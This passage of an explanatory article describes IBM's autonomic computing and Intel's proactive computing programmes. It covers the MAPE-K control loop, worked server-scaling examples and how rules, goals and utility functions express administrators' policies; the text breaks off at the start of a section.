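# Proactive and autonomic computing: machines that manage themselves and act before being asked

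## Two answers to having more computers than people can run

Autonomic computing and proactive computing are two research programmes, both dating from around 2000, for computers that work without a person directing each step. Autonomic computing came from IBM and concerns systems that configure, tune, repair and protect themselves according to goals that people set. Proactive computing concerns systems that act on what they sense or predict, without waiting for a request. It came from David Tennenhouse, who had run the Information Technology Office at DARPA, the US military's research agency, before he moved to Intel. Both programmes were responses to the concern that there would be far more computers than people had the attention to manage.

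Both were departures from interactive computing, in which a person does something, the machine responds, and the person does the next thing. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) is the classic description of that arrangement, written when it hardly existed. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, and the computer would do the searching, calculating and plotting. Licklider recorded his own working hours in 1957 and found, from what he admitted was a sample of one, that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think, which meant hunting for information, drawing graphs and converting other people's data into comparable form. The computers of the day could not help much, because their users had to specify a whole problem in advance. Licklider imagined a military commander who formulates a problem today, sees a programmer tomorrow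 and gets 47 seconds of calculation next week, after the battle is over.

Interactive computing closed that gap by putting a person into every exchange. Licklider called this symbiosis an interim stage, which might last 10 years or 500, before machines outdid people at most kinds of thinking. He also described a less happy arrangement in existing large control systems, where engineers had tried to automate everything, fallen short, and left the operators with whatever remained. He called these systems "semi-automatic", and the people in them were there more to help the machine than to be helped by it.

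Three decades later, in *The Computer for the 21st Century* (1991), Mark Weiser of the Xerox research centre PARC proposed putting hundreds of computers in each room, from inch-sized tabs to wall displays. He called this ubiquitous computing, and people would use the machines with as little thought as they give to the electric motors in a car. Light switches, thermostats and ovens already contained computers. Most of his devices still served a person who was looking at them or carrying them. In his sketch of a future morning, an alarm clock detects that its owner is stirring, says "coffee?" and waits for a yes. Having to answer a few hundred such devices would be a burden, even though answering one is not.

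### IBM and the cost of upkeep

Paul Horn, IBM's head of research, presented his answer to the National Academy of Engineering in March 2001. That October, he presented it to the wider industry in a manifesto, IBM's *Autonomic Computing*. eWeek's *IBM Pushes Autonomic Computing*, published that week, credits him with coining the term.

Horn argued that the industry's success had made computer systems too complex for people to manage. Processors, storage and networks had improved by factors of ten thousand to a million, and software had grown with them, with some operating environments exceeding 30 million lines of code. A single server could have hundreds of configuration choices, and no administrator could keep up with thousands of servers and other devices when decisions had to be made in minutes or seconds. Staff were also scarce. IBM cited estimates that a billion people and millions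 of businesses online would need more than 200 million technical workers, close to the population of the United States.

That last figure, 200 million, is more useful as a reason to automate than as a forecast. IBM attributed it only to "some estimates", and it seems to be based on the assumption that staff must grow in step with users, which automation prevents. Horn compared the problem to that of telephone exchanges, where AT&T introduced automatic switching in the 1920s and so met a demand that would otherwise have exceeded the supply of switchboard operators.

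*The dawning of the autonomic computing era*, a 2003 paper by Ganek and Corbi of IBM, gave more concrete numbers. It said that administration made up 60 to 75 percent of the cost of owning a database and that operator error caused about 40 percent of outages. Ganek and Corbi blamed the errors on systems that were too hard to understand and on managers having only seconds to decide, rather than on bad training. They also repeated a rule of thumb that each dollar spent on storage brought nine dollars of management cost, but it came from an executive at a storage-software firm, so it is less reliable than the other two figures. If the 40 percent figure is even roughly right, operators were often a source of failure as well as delay.

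Horn named his remedy after the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heart rate, temperature and digestion without conscious effort. Someone running for a train decides to run but does not work out how much faster to breathe. Horn wanted administrators, similarly, to decide what the business needed and leave the memory, servers and settings to the system. He also argued that automating one component, such as storage, would gain little if the systems that used it stayed unmanageable, just as a faster heartbeat would be disastrous without matching changes in breathing and blood pressure. He listed eight characteristics of an autonomic system, from knowledge of its own components to open standards. Later writers mostly keep four of them: self-configuration, self-optimisation, self-healing and self-protection.

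The analogy fails in one important respect, because people must give a data centre its goals, whereas nobody tells their nervous system what temperature to hold. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) defines autonomic systems as computing systems that manage themselves given high-level objectives from administrators. In this design, software called an autonomic manager monitors and adjusts each resource. Kephart and Chess expected the software to take over in stages, first gathering information, then offering advice, and then making lower-level decisions itself, which would leave people with fewer, higher-level decisions. IBM openly conceded that making systems simpler for people would mean building more complex ones.

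### Tennenhouse and the other 98 percent

IBM worried about how hard each system was to run, while Tennenhouse (2000), in *Proactive Computing*, started from the number of processors. He projected that manufacturers would ship about 8 billion processors in 2000 and that only about 150 million of them, or 2 percent, would go into laptops, desktops and servers. Vehicles would take 12 percent, robots 6 percent, and other embedded uses the remaining 80 percent. He complained that computer science had spent forty years on the 2 percent.

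These figures are projected shipments for a single year, not machines in use, and they include very simple chips. More than three quarters were 4-bit and 8-bit parts, the sort that runs a microwave oven, which needs no administrator. So the count by itself does not establish a management problem. Tennenhouse's case depends on such devices being networked. He thought this could multiply the number of nodes on the Internet by another fifty times, and he was planning for a world in which networked computers outnumber people by a hundred or a thousand to one, too many for people to attend to each machine.

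His other reason was speed. If a person takes part in every step, the computer can only run at the person's pace, which is too slow for many physical processes. He therefore proposed connecting computers to their surroundings through sensors and actuators, letting them respond faster than people can, and moving people from operating them to supervising them. He placed this work within Weiser's ubiquitous computing, in an area he thought researchers had neglected: computing in the field, away from offices and screens.

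### What the programmes share

*Comparing autonomic and proactive computing*, by Want, Pering and Tennenhouse, published in IBM's journal in 2003, is the fullest comparison. All three authors worked at Intel and one had founded one of the programmes being compared, so this is a friendly account from one side.

They found a large overlap between the two approaches. Any system made of thousands of devices, whatever its purpose, has to configure, monitor and repair itself to stay running. Their example is Labscape, a joint project with the University of Washington to instrument a microbiology laboratory. Sensors track the reagents, vessels, equipment and staff, the system writes the notebook entry for the experiment, and software can check the record for contamination risks. Labscape needs autonomic computing to keep its components working together without a technician present, and proactive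 computing to follow the work at the bench and draw inferences from it.

Autonomic computing focuses on the complexity of computing systems themselves. Proactive computing is about monitoring and shaping the physical world, especially in kinds of work that office computers had barely touched. The difference shows in their lists of principles, eight from IBM and seven from Intel, which share only anticipation by name. IBM's list omits connection to the physical world, and Intel's omits defence against attack and open standards.

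The manifesto gives some reason not to draw the division too sharply. One of IBM's illustrations is a retail chain whose system reroutes stock between shops and orders more electric fans when climate models point to a heatwave, which is very different from tuning a server. A more reliable test is whether a given function manages the computing system or something outside it. Many real systems contain functions of both kinds.

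Neither programme counted on artificial intelligence. Horn said that overcoming the industry's largest obstacle did not require thinking machines. Want and colleagues considered handing control to "pure artificial intelligence", judged it out of reach for the near future, and settled for human supervision. On that reasoning, supervision is partly a stopgap, as symbiosis was for Licklider. The other reason for supervision is that people should decide what the machines are for, which applies however capable the machines are.

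### Automatic, autonomic, autonomous, proactive

The vocabulary is confusing, and even IBM's glossary gives "automatic" as one meaning of "autonomic". *Autonomic Networking* (Behringer, Pritikin and colleagues, 2015), which defines the terms for network engineers, makes a more useful distinction. An automatic process follows steps a person has laid down, as a start-up script does, and may need a person to adjust it when conditions change. An autonomic process adapts by itself, under high-level guidance.

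"Autonomous" refers to independence. Sterritt and Hinchey (2005), in *Autonomic Computing*, compare the dictionary definitions: an autonomic event happens involuntarily or from internal stimuli, while an autonomous agent is free of control by others. The dictionary also lists "autonomic" as a sense of "autonomous", so engineers did not create the confusion. Antsaklis, in *Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy*, defines autonomy by results, as the ability to achieve goals under uncertainty by whatever means, which usefully allows for degrees. A system often needs both properties. A deep-space probe has to choose its actions without waiting for Earth, and it cannot do so for long unless it also maintains itself. But a database that tunes its own memory may be thoroughly autonomic without controlling what it is used for.

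A proactive system acts on something it has sensed or predicted, without being asked first. "Proactive" has a weak sense, which requires only sensing, and a strong sense, which requires prediction. Tennenhouse's embedded processors are proactive in the weak sense. Want and colleagues leaned towards the strong sense and called anticipation a cornerstone.

The remaining two terms describe the person's role. A person in the loop takes part in each action. A person above the loop sets policy and steps in when needed, which requires being able to see what is happening and change it. Someone who can do neither is out of the loop. Behringer and colleagues made it a design principle for networks that an administrator's specific settings always override autonomic behaviour. They noted that designers of nuclear power plants sometimes choose the reverse, because they consider a well-defined algorithm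 more reliable than a human operator in a rare emergency.

### Five machines

A lamp timer is only automatic. It switches the lamp on at seven whether or not anyone is home, and someone has to reset it when the clocks change. Nobody has to ask it to act at seven, but it doesn't sense or predict anything, and it is only following the request its owner made when setting the dial.

The heating thermostat is harder to classify. IBM used it as the textbook example of feedback control, in which a machine compares its output with a target and keeps reducing the difference. It adjusts to an unexpectedly cold night, so it is more adaptive than the timer. But it regulates the room, not itself. It can't diagnose its own broken sensor, so it isn't autonomic in the stricter sense, which includes self-repair and self-protection. It is proactive in the weak sense, and the household is above the loop, free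 to turn the dial at any time, which is why Want and colleagues chose central heating as their example of human supervision. They then added a network of sensors and the family's calendar so that the system could plan around late workdays and holidays, which makes it proactive in the strong sense too.

Antilock brakes were Tennenhouse's example of a faster-than-human system already in wide use. The driver requests only the goal, stopping the car, and the controller releases and reapplies the brakes faster than any foot could. The driver is only just above the loop and can end the braking by lifting off the pedal, but can't veto a single pulse. The brakes could reasonably be called proactive or not, because they respond to a skid without further instruction, but only after the driver has started to brake.

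A server autoscaler, a program that adds machines to a service when traffic rises and removes them when it falls, comes closest to what IBM had in mind, because it manages a computing system. But if its only rule is to add a server whenever the processors are 70 percent busy, somebody has to rewrite that rule when the service changes and memory becomes the bottleneck. By the test of Behringer and colleagues, that makes the autoscaler partly automatic. They also observed that almost any network counts as self-managing if the "self" is defined broadly enough. Similarly, the servers here are self-adjusting only if the autoscaler is counted as part of the system. An autoscaler that adds capacity ahead of the usual morning rush is also proactive.

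The assistant that books a meeting unasked is proactive in the strong sense but need not be autonomic, because the booking has nothing to do with its own upkeep. Weiser's alarm clock, by contrast, predicted that its owner would want coffee and then asked her, so she stayed in the loop by mumbling one word. In the same story, the office computers prepare to log their user in as she enters the building but complete the step only when she reaches her room. The booking assistant goes further and acts on other people's calendars as well as its owner's. She is above the loop if she told it which meetings it may arrange and can see and cancel what it has done, but she isn't supervising it if she learns of the booking from a colleague who has already rearranged his afternoon.

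## The parts of a self-managing system and how its control loop works

Kephart and Chess call self-management the essence of autonomic computing. They mean that a system keeps itself running well as its components, workload and surroundings change, and when hardware or software fails, by accident or through an attack. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* divides self-management into four aspects, each largely done by hand in 2003.

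### Four jobs to take over

Self-configuration covers installing software and integrating it with existing systems. Most large data centres had grown haphazardly out of servers, routers and databases from different vendors, and a team of experts could need months to merge two systems or install a major e-commerce application. In an autonomic system, administrators would specify business goals. A new component would then detect the system's other components and register its own capabilities so that they could use it or adjust to it.

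Self-optimisation is mostly tuning. Few people knew how to adjust all of a database's settings, and speeding up one large subsystem could have unexpected effects on the rest of the system. A self-optimising system would monitor its own performance, experiment with its settings and learn which choices work. It would also find, check and apply software updates.

When a serious fault occurred, a team of programmers could spend several weeks tracing the cause, and sometimes the fault vanished before anyone explained it. Self-healing would give this job to a diagnostic program that reads the log files, requests extra measurements if needed, and looks for a known patch that fits the diagnosis. It would install the patch and test again, or alert a programmer if no patch existed.

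A self-protecting system would defend itself against attacks and cascading failures that local repairs had not stopped, and would use early warnings to prevent problems. Firewalls and intrusion detectors were already common, but people still had to decide how to protect the system. Huebscher and McCann (2008), in *A survey of Autonomic Computing*, also include protecting the system from a user who deletes an important file by mistake.

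These jobs overlap. White, Hanson and colleagues point out in *An Architectural Approach to Autonomic Computing* that a system that quickly replaces a web server after a hardware failure will also recover when an attacker crashes the server. But an attacker can hit many machines at once, whereas accidental failures tend to be unrelated, so defence often needs different rules for interpreting the same events. Kephart and Chess expected separate product teams to build the four aspects at first, and the aspects to merge later into general self-maintenance.

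### The manager and what it manages

A self-managing system is built from autonomic elements, each of which typically combines one or more managed elements with a single autonomic manager. A managed element is much the same as a component of an ordinary system, such as a disk array, a printer, a database or an old business application. At the largest scale, it can be a whole service or even a business. The manager is additional software that monitors and changes the managed elements, which an administrator would otherwise have to do.

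The manager needs sensors and effectors. Sensors supply measurements, which for a web server might include response time, processor load, and memory and disk use. Effectors, called actuators in control engineering, make changes, which can range from altering one setting to adding machines to a cluster.

Connecting a manager to real products is laborious because each product has its own commands, log formats and configuration files. *The Autonomic Computing Architecture* (Telford, 2004), a set of IBM slides, describes an adapter called a touchpoint that hides these differences behind a standard interface. Through the touchpoint, the manager can query the product's state, receive notifications, issue commands and respond to the product's requests. The manager also has sensors and effectors, so a higher-level manager can supervise it in the same way. For example, a manager for one database might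 receive its targets from a manager for a whole online shop.

Kephart and Chess thought the boundary between manager and managed element might eventually disappear, but it has lasted, at least as a way of describing these systems. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) still separates a "managing system" from a "managed system" and sorts research on language models by the steps of the manager's loop.

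### One pass through the loop

IBM's reference model for that loop has four steps (monitor, analyse, plan and execute), which all draw on shared knowledge, hence the name MAPE-K. In Telford's version, monitoring produces a symptom, analysis turns the symptom into a type of change, and planning turns the type of change into a plan to execute.

Suppose a web service runs on nine servers. Each request takes an average of 100 milliseconds of processing, and each server handles one request at a time, so they can handle at most 90 requests a second. On an ordinary morning, 45 requests arrive each second, the servers are busy half the time, and the average response time is 200 milliseconds, half of it spent waiting. Then the response time climbs to 900 milliseconds. The administrator's policy is to keep it below 400 milliseconds as cheaply as possible.

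The manager's sensors report the average response time of 900 milliseconds, along with traffic of 80 requests a second and processors busy 89 percent of the time. Memory use and the error rate have not changed. A single slow reading could be chance, so the manager waits until the average has stayed high for three minutes. It then combines the readings into a symptom, "response time over the limit during heavy traffic."

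Analysis determines whether anything needs to change and, if so, what kind of change. A fault could also have slowed the service, and extra servers would be a poor remedy for a fault. The manager therefore checks whether traffic is a sufficient explanation. If requests arrive at random and vary in length, a simple queueing model gives:

response time = processing time ÷ (1 − utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of time that the servers are busy. At the usual 50 percent, the formula gives 100 ÷ 0.5, or 200 milliseconds. At 80 requests out of a possible 90, it gives 900 milliseconds, which matches the measurement. The manager therefore determines that the service needs more capacity, not repairs.

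Planning compares ways to get that capacity, using the same formula.

| Plan | Predicted response time | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Restart the nine servers | 900 ms | Interrupts the service and cures nothing |
| Add one server | 500 ms | Still over the limit |
| Add two servers | 367 ms | Cost of two servers |
| Add seven servers | 200 ms | Cost of seven servers |
| Switch off product recommendations, cutting processing to 80 ms | 277 ms | Customers lose a feature |

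If the recommendations have to stay, adding two servers is the cheapest plan that works. Switching the recommendations off needs no new servers, but the manager's measurements don't include what the feature is worth to the business. That information has to come from the policy, whether people write it as a rule, a goal or a utility function.

Before acting, the manager can apply the plan to its model of the system and check that the result breaks no constraint, such as a limit on software licences. Huebscher and McCann consider this a great advantage of keeping a model, provided the model mirrors the real system. The manager then executes the plan by taking two machines from a spare pool, installing and starting the service on them, checking that they return correct pages, and sending them traffic.

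The shared knowledge includes the policy, the model, the symptom, the chosen plan and the outcome. If the response time settles at 380 milliseconds, the model was nearly right. If it settles at 600, the model is missing something, and the manager can use that result on its next pass.

Without such a record, a manager has only current readings to go on. If the two new servers take five minutes to start, it will measure 900 milliseconds again a minute later and order two more servers, and then another two. Huebscher and McCann call this stateless approach very limited. Delay can cause problems even with a good record, because the rush may end while the servers are starting, and they will no longer be needed.

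### An upgrade that goes wrong

Kephart and Chess imagine an accounting system that upgrades itself. The system finds an upgrade, rates its advertised features as worthwhile and installs it, adding five software modules, each an autonomic element. Minutes later, regression testers, programs that check whether software still gives the right results after a change, find faulty output in three of the five. In the accompanying drawing, the old version gives an amount as $1102.98 and the new one gives it as $102.98.

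The system immediately goes back to the old version, before identifying the cause. This order makes sense because the company needs correct accounts at once and can wait for the explanation.

The system then has to work out which of the three modules is at fault. A module can produce wrong output because its own code is wrong or because another module has given it wrong figures. One element, the dependency analyser, periodically probes the system to learn which modules rely on which. Another, the problem determiner, combines that information with the log files. If two of the modules take their figures from the third, for example, the third is probably the source of the error. The problem determiner sends a ticket with its findings to a software developer, who debugs the module and makes it available for future upgrades.

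People still make several of the decisions. The developer has to work out what the module should have done and rewrite it. Someone chose the regression tests, and an error that no test covers would go into the accounts unnoticed. Someone also set the policy that lets the system install upgrades without asking. Kephart and Chess acknowledge elsewhere that recovery is hard for software that stores a lot of data, but the example leaves this out. Going back to the old modules does not correct any wrong entries that the new ones made in those few minutes.

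### Suppliers that can say no

The accounting modules depend on one another, and in a large system these dependencies keep changing. Kephart and Chess wanted elements to arrange their own dependencies while the system runs, without an administrator configuring each one.

For example, a database that needs more storage can find it through a registry, a directory of what each element offers and how to contact it. The available storage systems have already listed themselves there. The database queries the registry for their addresses, contacts the candidates and selects the most suitable.

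The two sides then negotiate. In the simplest cases, the provider accepts requests until it runs out of capacity, or posts a price that the other side can accept or reject. More complex negotiations can involve auctions or several rounds of offers covering price, service level and priority. White and colleagues give the example of a provider that cannot meet the requested terms and instead offers slower individual transactions but a greater total volume. Once the two sides agree, they reserve the resources they need, and the provider may take on subcontractors. Each side then monitors whether the other is keeping to the agreement.

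If the storage becomes too slow, the database can demand the agreed service, renegotiate, or end the relationship and return to the registry to find another supplier. It often doesn't need to find out what went wrong, since switching suppliers solves the problem whatever the cause. Switching works best with suppliers that keep no data between requests. Storage does keep data, so White and colleagues suggest that the database maintain two identical copies and send every transaction to both. If one fails, the database pauses, finds a replacement and fills it from the surviving copy.

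Unlike an ordinary web service, which carries out the requests it receives, an autonomic element provides a service only if doing so is consistent with its goals. White and colleagues require it to reject any request that would violate its policies or existing agreements. If a storage system has committed its last terabyte to the payroll application, it must refuse a database's request for that space, because granting it would break the agreement with payroll. To decide, the element only has to check the request against a list of its commitments. White and colleagues also forbid back channels through which one element could alter another directly, because an element can't guarantee its service if others can change its internals.

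Kephart and Chess describe the elements as agents because, like software agents in general, they act without step-by-step instructions, issue their own requests and pursue goals. Treating them as agents also changes how commands work. In White and colleagues' architecture, an element receives a directive from a managing element like any other request, and checks whether the sender has the authority to give it. The sender "may expect, but not assume" that the recipient will comply. If two managing elements send conflicting directives, the recipient has to resolve the conflict.

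In White and colleagues' approach, an element must refuse a new policy that would break its existing policies or agreements, although a sender with full authority can replace the old policies. Behringer and colleagues' rule for networks is much simpler: an administrator's specific settings always take precedence. White and colleagues' approach protects commitments that an administrator may have forgotten, but it probably slows down urgent changes, because the administrator must first find out which commitment is blocking them.

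IBM tested part of this design in a prototype data centre, which Chess, Segal and colleagues describe in *Unity*. Ideally, each element started with only a short description of its role and the address of the registry. It then used the registry to find the other elements it needed, including a repository that held the administrators' policies. None knew in advance where the others were, and most did not know how many there would be.

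Chess and colleagues admit that the system "cheats" at start-up. One element, the resource arbiter, decided which other elements were needed and had them started, whereas in the full vision each element would arrange its own suppliers. Only the policy repository had a self-healing cluster, in which several copies share their data and a new copy replaces any that fails. The registry remained a single point of failure. Administrators still wrote the high-level policies and could reserve particular servers for testing.

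Tesauro, Chess and colleagues call Unity's architecture decentralised in *A Multi-Agent Systems Approach to Autonomic Computing*. The term fits how the elements found one another better than how they started or shared the servers, since the arbiter controlled startup and server allocation. Unity is therefore good evidence that elements can find each other and connect without a person specifying every link, but much weaker evidence for open bargaining among many independent elements. Such elements could also react to one another in unstable ways.

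### Collecting, advising, acting

Kephart and Chess expected people to let software move from collecting information to advising and then to acting, as they came to trust it and the technology improved. Ganek and Corbi give IBM's more detailed version, which has five levels: basic, managed, predictive, adaptive and autonomic. At the basic level, staff look after each part of the system separately. At the managed level, a console shows the slow web service's response time, traffic and processor load together, and the administrator works out the cause and what to do about it. At the predictive level, the software recommends adding two servers and a person approves. At the adaptive level, the software adds them itself to meet a service agreement. At the autonomic level, business policy governs the whole operation, including how much a fast response is worth, and people monitor the business results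 or change the objectives.

The software takes over the loop's monitoring step first, then analysis and planning, and execution last. Execution is easy to automate (a short program can start two servers), but it comes last because mistakes in the earlier steps do little harm while a person reviews the recommendations. Without that review, mistakes take effect immediately.

The stages also let people gather evidence before they hand over control. An administrator can compare several months of recommendations with what worked. Kephart and Chess similarly suggest running new elements alongside established, trusted ones that do the same job. They thought this might be necessary because it would be very hard to reproduce the size and complexity of the real system in a test. Neither method provides much evidence about rare emergencies, which may not occur during the trial.

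The last stage was a long way off when IBM described it. Telford's own scale runs from fixed code, through adjustable parameters and scripts, to policies that cover several resources. In 2004 he placed most customers at parameters and scripts.

Huebscher and McCann found IBM's levels too vague, and too focused on traditional business systems, to classify the research they surveyed. They proposed four categories instead:

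- **Support:** self-management improves one part of a larger system, such as its network or its monitoring.
- **Core:** self-management runs the main application from end to end but does not take account of higher-level human goals.
- **Autonomous:** the system adapts to its surroundings and overcomes failures, but does not measure its own performance and adjust its work to meet performance goals.
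- **Autonomic:** the system measures its own performance and adapts in order to meet goals such as a service agreement.

IBM's levels mainly track how much work staff still do, whereas these categories describe how much of the system manages itself and for what purpose. A space probe could therefore need very little human help and still not count as "autonomic". Huebscher and McCann also considered a fifth category, for systems that improve the logic behind their own decisions. In most or all of the work they surveyed, people had more or less fixed that logic in advance. They said that some of their classifications were highly subjective.

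### Does a restart script count?

Many administrators have written a script that checks every minute whether a program is running and restarts it if it has crashed. This is a kind of self-healing, and nobody has to ask for each restart. The script also has something like a sensor and an effector.

The script would still fail most tests for being autonomic. Huebscher and McCann report that researchers were starting to reserve the word for systems whose decisions change with current conditions, and increasingly for those that show more than one of the four aspects. The script has one aspect and one response. If the program crashes because the disk is full, the script will restart it every minute until someone notices. A better version might treat the third crash in a row as a different problem, check the disk, and choose between clearing space and moving the program to another machine. That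 version analyses and plans, but it still only does repairs.

Telford's example of a policy-driven manager makes the boundary less clear. The manager receives an "application stopped" event, checks the state of the service and restarts the application, which is almost exactly what the script does. Telford nevertheless ranks policies above scripts, and describes a policy for a single resource as a declarative version of a script that monitors and reacts. An administrator can read and change the policy without programming, and the same manager can apply many other policies. This helps the people who maintain the system, but the software is no more adaptive than the script in handling this one fault.

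White and colleagues set the strictest requirements. An autonomic element must configure, heal, optimise and protect itself, deal with problems locally where possible, describe its service accurately, negotiate, keep its agreements and obey policies. A database that tunes itself well but can't negotiate for storage would fail. This standard is useful for designing elements that have to work together, but it excludes too much to serve as a general definition, including much of what Huebscher and McCann put under "support". A more workable test is whether the software chooses its response based on the current situation and a goal that people have set. The self-tuning database passes that test, but the simple restart script doesn't.

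A database that tunes itself well but cannot report why it changed a setting is harder to classify, but it is autonomic on the accounts of White and colleagues and of Ganek and Corbi. White and colleagues require interfaces through which authorised elements can read an element's logs, run tests on it and see which policies it is following, but they do not require the element to give reasons. Ganek and Corbi describe a web server that detects an approaching freeze, finds from past problems that its caches are probably too small, enlarges them and sends the administrator a report that covers only what it did.

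It would be difficult to supervise, though. Huebscher and McCann stress that in a critical situation, such as a hardware fault, administrators must quickly understand what is happening and why, or they may make the wrong repair. A manager that works through the MAPE-K loop can provide much of the explanation with little extra work if it records each symptom, the plans it compared and the results it predicted. In the web-service example, an administrator could see from the table of plans why two servers were added at ten in the morning. Reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trying actions and observing the consequences, does not need an explicit model of the system, which is one reason researchers adopted it for autonomic computing. However, a manager that learned its tuning this way may not have such a table.

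## Telling a self-managing system what is wanted

The manager in the web-service example could not measure what the product recommendations were worth to the shop. People have to decide this beforehand and write it into a policy that software can apply. In 2004 Kephart and his IBM colleague William Walsh distinguished three kinds of policy (action rules, goals and utility functions), which divide the work differently between the person and the machine.

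### Rules, goals and utility functions

An action rule pairs a condition with an action. White and colleagues describe a rule that raises a program's share of the processor by 5 percent whenever its response time exceeds two seconds. The machine only has to measure the response time and carry out the action, but the person writing the rule has to know much more, including that a shortage of processor time is slowing the program. If the real cause is a slow disk, the rule will keep granting processor time without making the program faster. Rules also go out of date as demand changes. Adding two servers was the right response to 80 requests a second, but at 120 requests a second, eleven servers would still fall further behind every minute.

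A goal, such as "response time must not exceed two seconds," describes the condition to reach and leaves the method to the machine. The person no longer needs to understand the program's inner workings, but the machine now needs a model, such as the queueing formula, to work out which actions will achieve the goal. Goals are limited because they only sort states into acceptable and unacceptable. Walsh, Tesauro and colleagues point out in *Utility Functions in Autonomic Systems* that a manager with only a goal will accept any acceptable state and won't try to improve on it. Under a 400-millisecond limit, it treats a response time of 399 milliseconds the same as one of 100, and 401 milliseconds the same as ten seconds. If the manager can't meet the limit, it has no basis for choosing the least harmful failure.

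A utility function gives each possible state a number for how desirable it is, usually in money. Suppose that keeping the response time under 400 milliseconds earns the shop $100 an hour, the recommendations earn another $20, and each extra server costs $5 an hour. Adding two servers then yields 100 + 20 − 10, or $110 an hour, while switching off the recommendations yields $100. The manager therefore adds the servers. If a server cost $12 an hour, adding two would yield only $96, and the manager would switch off the recommendations instead.

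With a utility function, the machine has to predict the outcome of each option and search for the best one, which is more than a goal requires. The person's task is also harder, but in a different way, because someone has to know that the recommendations earn $20 an hour, even if nobody needs to know how the servers work. Kephart (2005), in *Research Challenges of Autonomic Computing*, writes that people find utility functions "difficult and awkward to specify", although he considers them and goals the key to the field's future. Many practical policies combine the two. For example, "Below 400 milliseconds, as cheaply as possible" sets a goal for speed and a simple utility function for cost.

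### When two policies conflict

Two rules conflict when both conditions hold and the actions are incompatible. One rule might add a server when responses are slow, and another might remove one when electricity use passes a limit. If both apply on a busy afternoon, the machine can only follow a fixed order of priority or keep adding and removing the same server, because neither rule contains information about how much its purpose matters.

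Conflicts between goals can be hard even to detect. Kephart describes a database that has to answer a certain number of queries a minute and complete a full backup every 24 hours. Its optimiser calculates that the queries need 25 percent more bandwidth and 10 percent more memory. Its planner calculates that the backup must start immediately, at high priority, to finish in time. It is hard to tell whether these plans are compatible, because one lists resources and the other gives a start time and a priority, and the software may have produced them at different moments.

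White and colleagues require an element to refuse any policy that would break its existing ones, but this rule helps only with contradictions that are visible when the policy arrives. The database's two obligations, for example, conflict only when it is busy. Kephart's 2005 slides, *Autonomic Computing Research Challenges*, list conflict detection as an open problem both when people design policies and while the system runs.

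Utility functions turn a conflict between goals into a trade-off. If a late backup costs $50 and an hour of slow queries costs $30, the database should delay the queries. This works only if both values are on the same scale, and real products often had no common scale. *The Utility of Utility* (Kephart, 2011) describes two IBM products that had to cooperate. One allocated servers and needed an estimate of how often an application would miss its response-time goal with a given number of servers. The other managed the application but could report only how many processor cycles the application needed. IBM's researchers eventually got the products to exchange a single quantity, the value of each possible number of servers, but had to make the change in steps because the products had different release schedules.

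### Servers allocated by value

The researchers had tried that exchange in Unity, the prototype data centre. Walsh and colleagues gave each application a manager and a utility function for the service its customers received. The manager translated this into a value for servers by calculating, for every number of servers R it might receive:

value of R servers = max over C of U(S(C, R, D′), D′)

Here D′ is the demand the manager forecasts, C is a choice of settings, S is the service its model predicts, and U is the utility of that service. The manager tries the possible settings and keeps the best result. The resource arbiter then chooses the division of servers with the highest total value. The arbiter needs no information about what the applications do, so people can add a new kind of application without rewriting the arbiter.

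Calculating the whole curve can take a lot of computation. In *Cooperative Negotiation in Autonomic Systems using Incremental Utility Elicitation*, Boutilier, Das and colleagues therefore explored having the arbiter request a few values at a time as it settles a conflict over resources.

The experiment used three servers and two applications. One application simulated an online trading platform. Its utility was near 1,000 when responses were fast and dropped steeply at response times of around 30 milliseconds. The other was a batch job, background work with no customer waiting, whose utility rose with the number of servers, up to about 300. The arbiter started with one server for trading and two for the batch job. When trading demand rose, it moved a second server to trading. Demand then rose so high that even three servers could not have made responses fast enough to yield any utility, and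 the arbiter gave all three to the batch job. After the peak passed, it gave all three to trading, then released two as demand fell.

Late in the run, the researchers moved the drop in the trading curve from 30 to 40 milliseconds. The trading manager recalculated its values and could now achieve high utility with fewer servers. This policy change altered the allocation without anyone reconfiguring a server.

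This is good evidence that the mechanism works, but it comes from one illustrative run of under ten minutes. Walsh and colleagues did not compare the mechanism with a fixed split or with simple goals. They had measured the trading platform's performance in advance with one, two and three servers, which they acknowledge would be infeasible for a more complex system. They also left out the business lost while a server changes jobs. In *Utility-Function-Driven Resource Allocation in Autonomic Systems*, Tesauro, Das and colleagues (2005) compared a queueing model and reinforcement learning as other ways to estimate what servers are worth. Kephart lists 16 hours of overnight training for the learning method in his slides, and he wrote in later notes that it performed well in the end but poorly during the long training period.

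When the trading customers' demand peaked, the arbiter took all their servers away. This was optimal under the utility function, which gave a slow response no more value than no response. Actual traders would probably prefer a slow page to no page, in which case the fault was in the utility function, not in how the system optimised it.

### Ten servers and two swapped numbers

A simpler case lets us measure the loss from such an error. Suppose a company has ten servers to divide between a gold and a bronze service. Gold is worth 9√n with n servers, and bronze is worth 3√(10 − n) with the rest. Because of the square roots, each additional server adds less value to a service than the one before.

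| Gold servers | Bronze servers | Gold value | Bronze value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 18.0 |
| 2 | 8 | 12.7 | 8.5 | 21.2 |
| 5 | 5 | 20.1 | 6.7 | 26.8 |
| 8 | 2 | 25.5 | 4.2 | 29.7 |
| 9 | 1 | 27.0 | 3.0 | 30.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 28.5 | 0.0 | 28.5 |

At the best split, a little more capacity would be worth the same to either service, so 9/(2√n) = 3/(2√(10 − n)). This gives n = 9 and a total of 30.

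Now suppose the administrator swaps the two weights by mistake. The manager maximises 3√n + 9√(10 − n) and gives gold one server. The true total is 18, so the company loses 40 percent of the value, although no component has failed. The manager's formula still gives a total of 30, the highest possible score, so a dashboard showing it would look perfect.

An administrator can easily give a self-managing system the wrong priorities. In one IBM product shown in Kephart's 2005 slides, the administrator enters a target response time and an "importance" for each class of customer. Gold has a target of 150 milliseconds and an importance of 1, while silver has 250 milliseconds and an importance of 50. The smaller number apparently marks the more important class, so an administrator who assumed the opposite would reverse the priorities.

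The slides also combine the two classes by taking the lower of their utilities, whereas Walsh and colleagues add them. For the ten servers, maximising the lower utility gives gold one server, because both services are then worth 9. The swapped weights produced the same split, but here every weight is correct. A company that doesn't want to neglect any customers might choose this rule deliberately, but one that wants the most revenue would lose 40 percent through a choice that the form for entering targets doesn't display.

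### Fewer errors with larger consequences

*The Vision of Autonomic Computing* contains a short argument about mistakes of this kind:

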